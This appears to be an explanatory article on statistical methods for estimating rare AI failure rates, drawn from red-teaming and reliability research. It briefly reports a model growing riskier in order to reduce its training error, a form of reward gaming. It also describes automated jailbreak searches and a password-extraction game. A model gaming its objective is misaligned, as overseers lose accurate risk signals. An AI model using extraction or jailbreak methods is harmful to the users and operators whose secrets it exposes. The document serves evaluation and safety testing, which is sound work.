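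The failure rate among tests chosen this way can't be used as the failure rate across all requests. If 2% of the company's requests involve long contracts and fail 46% of the time, while the rest fail 1% of the time, the assistant fails on about 1.9% of all requests. A tester who tried only long contracts would report 46%. A universal jailbreak is an extreme case, since it lets a tester produce failures almost at will. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that people often draw unsupported conclusions about safety by comparing attack success rates that aren't comparable.

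### Mapping where models fail

Continuing to test a condition that has already produced failures is useful only if failures cluster. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, looked for clusters by sorting harmful prompts on two scales: how indirectly the prompt makes its request, and how much authority the user claims. They divided each scale into 25 steps, giving a grid of 625 cells. Their search program repeatedly altered an existing prompt and kept the new version if it drew a more harmful answer than any earlier prompt in its cell. Two other models scored the answers for harm from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure.

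Llama-3-8B failed in 370 of the 394 cells that the search reached, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 146 of 227, and GPT-5-Mini failed in none of about 450. When Munshi and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B with an older method called PAIR, they reached 395 cells but found failures in only 73. GPT-OSS-20B therefore failed in 64% of the explored cells with the newer search and 18% with PAIR.

Munshi and colleagues also ran a smaller search on five other models: Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick and three Claude models. All five failed in the same 28 of the grid's 625 cells, and none failed in 296. At least one model should have failed in each of the other 329 cells, but the reported counts for these add up to only 193, so they are incomplete. The 296 cells aren't necessarily safe, since the search reached only 19% to 28% of the grid in each model.

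To compare two models' maps, Munshi and colleagues divided the number of cells in both by the number in either, and got values from 0.48 to 0.69. For two maps of equal size, this means about 65% to 82% of the cells in one are also in the other. Two random sets that each covered a quarter of the grid would share only about a quarter of their cells. Another model's map is therefore a sensible place to start testing, although some of the overlap probably comes from using the same search on every model.

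### Correcting for targeted tests

Failures can cluster even in a model that almost never fails. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999% accuracy), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They collected several answers to each version and used the majority answer, which removes most random errors.

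A single value often accounted for most of the remaining failures. In a juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

A tester can use such a pattern to measure a rare failure with fewer tests. Ordinary random testing is very expensive here. To measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a typical error of a tenth of that rate, a tester would need about ten million tests. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by testing failure-prone inputs more often and then giving each result the weight

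weight = P / Q

where P is the input's probability in ordinary use and Q is its probability in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of inputs contain a troublesome value, and a tester gives half of 10,000 tests to those inputs.

| | Inputs with the value | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary use | 2% | 98% |
| True failure rate | 4% | 0.02% |
| Tests | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures found | 200 | 1 |
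| Weight of each failure | 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96 |
| Weighted failures | 8 | 1.96 |

The tester found 201 failures, or 2% of the tests. The weighted total is 9.96, which gives the correct rate of about 0.1%. Ten thousand ordinary tests would give the same rate on average, but they would find only about ten failures, so the typical error would be 32%. With the targeted tests, it is about 20%.

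Most of that error now comes from the single failure among the other inputs, since chance could easily have made it none or two. For the most precise estimate, the number of tests in each group should be proportional to

share of ordinary use × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the group's failure rate. In this example, only 22% of the tests should go to inputs with the troublesome value. A tester who wants to find failures would give them all of the tests.

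Testers rarely know in advance which values tend to produce failures. Kim and colleagues began with random inputs, shifted the tests toward values that appeared in failures, and repeated this ten times. They also kept 10% to 50% of the final tests random, so that a failure in a rarely tested group couldn't receive a very large weight. Most of their estimates needed less than half as many tests as random sampling to reach the same precision.

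The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem with a majority vote of 16 answers. With a vote of four, there was almost no saving on that problem because random slips spread the failures out. There was also little or no saving on a problem the model got wrong 2.6% of the time, where failures were less concentrated.

Reweighting also works across different answers to the same question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 1,000 targeted answers gave estimates of harm close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) shift sampling effort toward partial answers that seem likely to end in failure while the model is still writing them.

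### Forecasting from near misses

Importance sampling requires the tester to cause failures, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) warns that causing many severe ones can be dangerous even in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to forecast from near misses instead.

They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, p, which is the probability that an answer to that query shows the bad behavior. A query with p = 0.0001 will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once, but it is much closer to failure than one with p = 0.000001. Jones and colleagues convert p to a score:

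ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line to them, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ:

ln S = aψ + b

In a deployment of n queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that a single query in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has p above 0.000001 and one in 1,000 has p above 0.0001. The factor is then 2/3, and the tester can extrapolate by multiplying −ln p by 2/3 for each further tenfold increase.

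| Number of queries | −ln p of the riskiest query | p of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

The tester may never have seen a failure, but should still expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one query that causes a failure in about 1 of every 60 attempts. Many small risks can also add up. If each of the 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

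Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on attempts to get harmful instructions from four Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some misses were much larger. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line-based forecasts.

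The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues considered a team that could generate attacks with a cheap model or with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per attack. Choosing by forecast gave the model that would find the riskier query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. The forecast was right 79% of the time when the two results differed by a factor of more than 100.

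These tests mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model and users bring new kinds of request.

### When the forecast misses a bad condition

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out why the forecast goes wrong and found one source of error that usually makes it too high. The method assumes that 1 in 1,001 queries would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but scores above that level are nearly 1.8 times as rare, when averaged on a logarithmic scale. The distortion is smaller for the next few scores, so the fitted line usually rises too fast. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that the line overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it.

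The more dangerous error occurs when the test set lacks a rare kind of query that is especially likely to cause failures. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation with a game in which a model must not reveal a secret password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were the most effective kind, which ended in text optimized to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

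Something similar may happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

A better forecasting formula can't solve this if scores on common queries carry little information about scores on rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the second from the first, and train the model to reduce the error. The model could also reduce the error by becoming riskier. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. To prevent this, they use only the parts of each training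 update that would lower a risk score.

In the password game, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to keep the password secret, or correcting the original forecasts afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made leaks far rarer. The model also had not just learned to leak later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none after.

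The second experiment used a small program that moves through a grid toward a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so most test sets of 96 layouts had none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. The training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for a higher reward, which reduced it by a factor of 15. After a further correction to the forecasts, these factors rose to 52 and 26, respectively.

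This remedy needs training examples of the rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and layouts, but only in kinds of task the model had trained on. The remedy can't make the forecast reliable for a condition nobody has thought of, so testers still have to look for new conditions.

### The chance of a new kind of failure

A tester can estimate how much remains to be found from the failures seen only once. *STADS* (2018) applies to software testing an estimate that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes:

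P(next test reveals a new kind of failure) ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

If 1,000 ordinary sessions revealed 40 kinds of failure, 15 of them only once, the next session has about a 1.5% chance of revealing a new kind. That figure doesn't show how many kinds remain, since one common unseen kind could produce the same chance as a thousand very rare ones.

A tester who checks the estimate repeatedly and stops as soon as it looks low may have stopped when it was low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The researchers tried it on sessions drawn at random, with repeats, from about 5,000 records of people using coding agents. An AI judge and a clustering program had sorted the failures into 538 kinds.

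It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. Using an automatic labeler, with people checking a sample of its labels, reduced the number of checked labels to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943. If the tester sorts failures into broader categories, new categories run out sooner.

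Red-team results can make this estimate far too low. If the company's tester tries only long contracts, the same few kinds of failure will soon recur, and the estimate will approach zero even though nobody has tested poor scans. The method of Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for targeted tests with the same P/Q weights, but only if the tester knows the probability of choosing each test and never excludes a kind of input that users will send.

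### Why a run of successes can mislead

If tests are independent, a system that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 straight successes are evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But failures often come in bursts, so the tests may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change.

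They use a model with two numbers. The average failure rate is x, and λ (lambda) is the probability that a failure follows another failure. For the average to remain x, the probability of a failure after a success must be

(1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

With x = 0.01 and λ = 0.9, this is about 0.001. The system still fails 1% of the time, but its failures come in runs of ten on average, and a new run begins only about once in a thousand tests. The probability of 300 straight successes is then

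0.99 × 0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.73

The run of successes is therefore weak evidence against a 1% failure rate. The tester would need nearly 3,000 successes in a row to have evidence as strong as 300 independent successes would provide.

Testing under one condition has the same effect. Three hundred drives on a clear afternoon provide almost no evidence about failures in glare. During Anthropic's routing fault, ten messages in one conversation mostly tested one server.

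Salako and Zhao also calculated the lowest confidence in a system consistent with an assessor's limited prior beliefs. If the assessor thought that the tests might be correlated, this confidence first rose with the number of successes and then fell. A very long run without failures can mean that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. In some cases, a few failures justified more confidence than none, because they were evidence against strong correlation. If the assessor also thought that the software might be free of faults, more successes never reduced confidence, but they couldn't raise it to certainty.

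### A test plan

Suppose the company has 400 tests to spend on its assistant after the error with the long contract. It could divide them as follows.

| Tests | Number | How to choose them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 100 | At random from real use | Estimating the failure rate |
| New conditions | 100 | Five different tasks in each of 20 conditions | Finding other bad conditions |
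| Long contracts | 150 | Other tasks and other contracts | Finding failures to fix |
| Reserve | 50 | After seeing the other results | Following up new failures and checking fixes |

Five tests are enough for a first look at a new condition, at least with the failure rates in the worked example. A condition that badly affected the assistant would cause at least one failure in five tests 99% of the time. Five successes would reduce the probability that the condition is bad from 0.20 to about 0.003. If the tester used all 100 tests on one new condition, the probability for each of the other 19 would stay at 0.20.

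If only one of the five tasks fails, the probability that the condition is bad is 0.09, so the tester should move on. Two failures raise it to 0.73, so the tester should use the reserve on conditions with at least two. Each test should start a new session, and the five tasks should include refusals and crisis-line warnings, where even a rare failure could do serious harm.

If long contracts make up 2% of requests and fail 46% of the time, while other requests fail 1% of the time, giving long contracts about 9% of the tests would produce the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate. The plan gives them 37.5% because the company also wants to find failures to fix. If three long-contract tasks in a row succeed, the tester should move the remaining long-contract tests to other conditions.

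The 100 ordinary requests would probably reveal only about two failures, too few for a good estimate alone. The tester can include the targeted results by recording the probability that the plan would choose each test and applying the P/Q weights. Because a quarter of the tests are ordinary requests, no weight can exceed four. Tests picked on a hunch have no known probability, so they should count toward the list of failures but not toward the rate.
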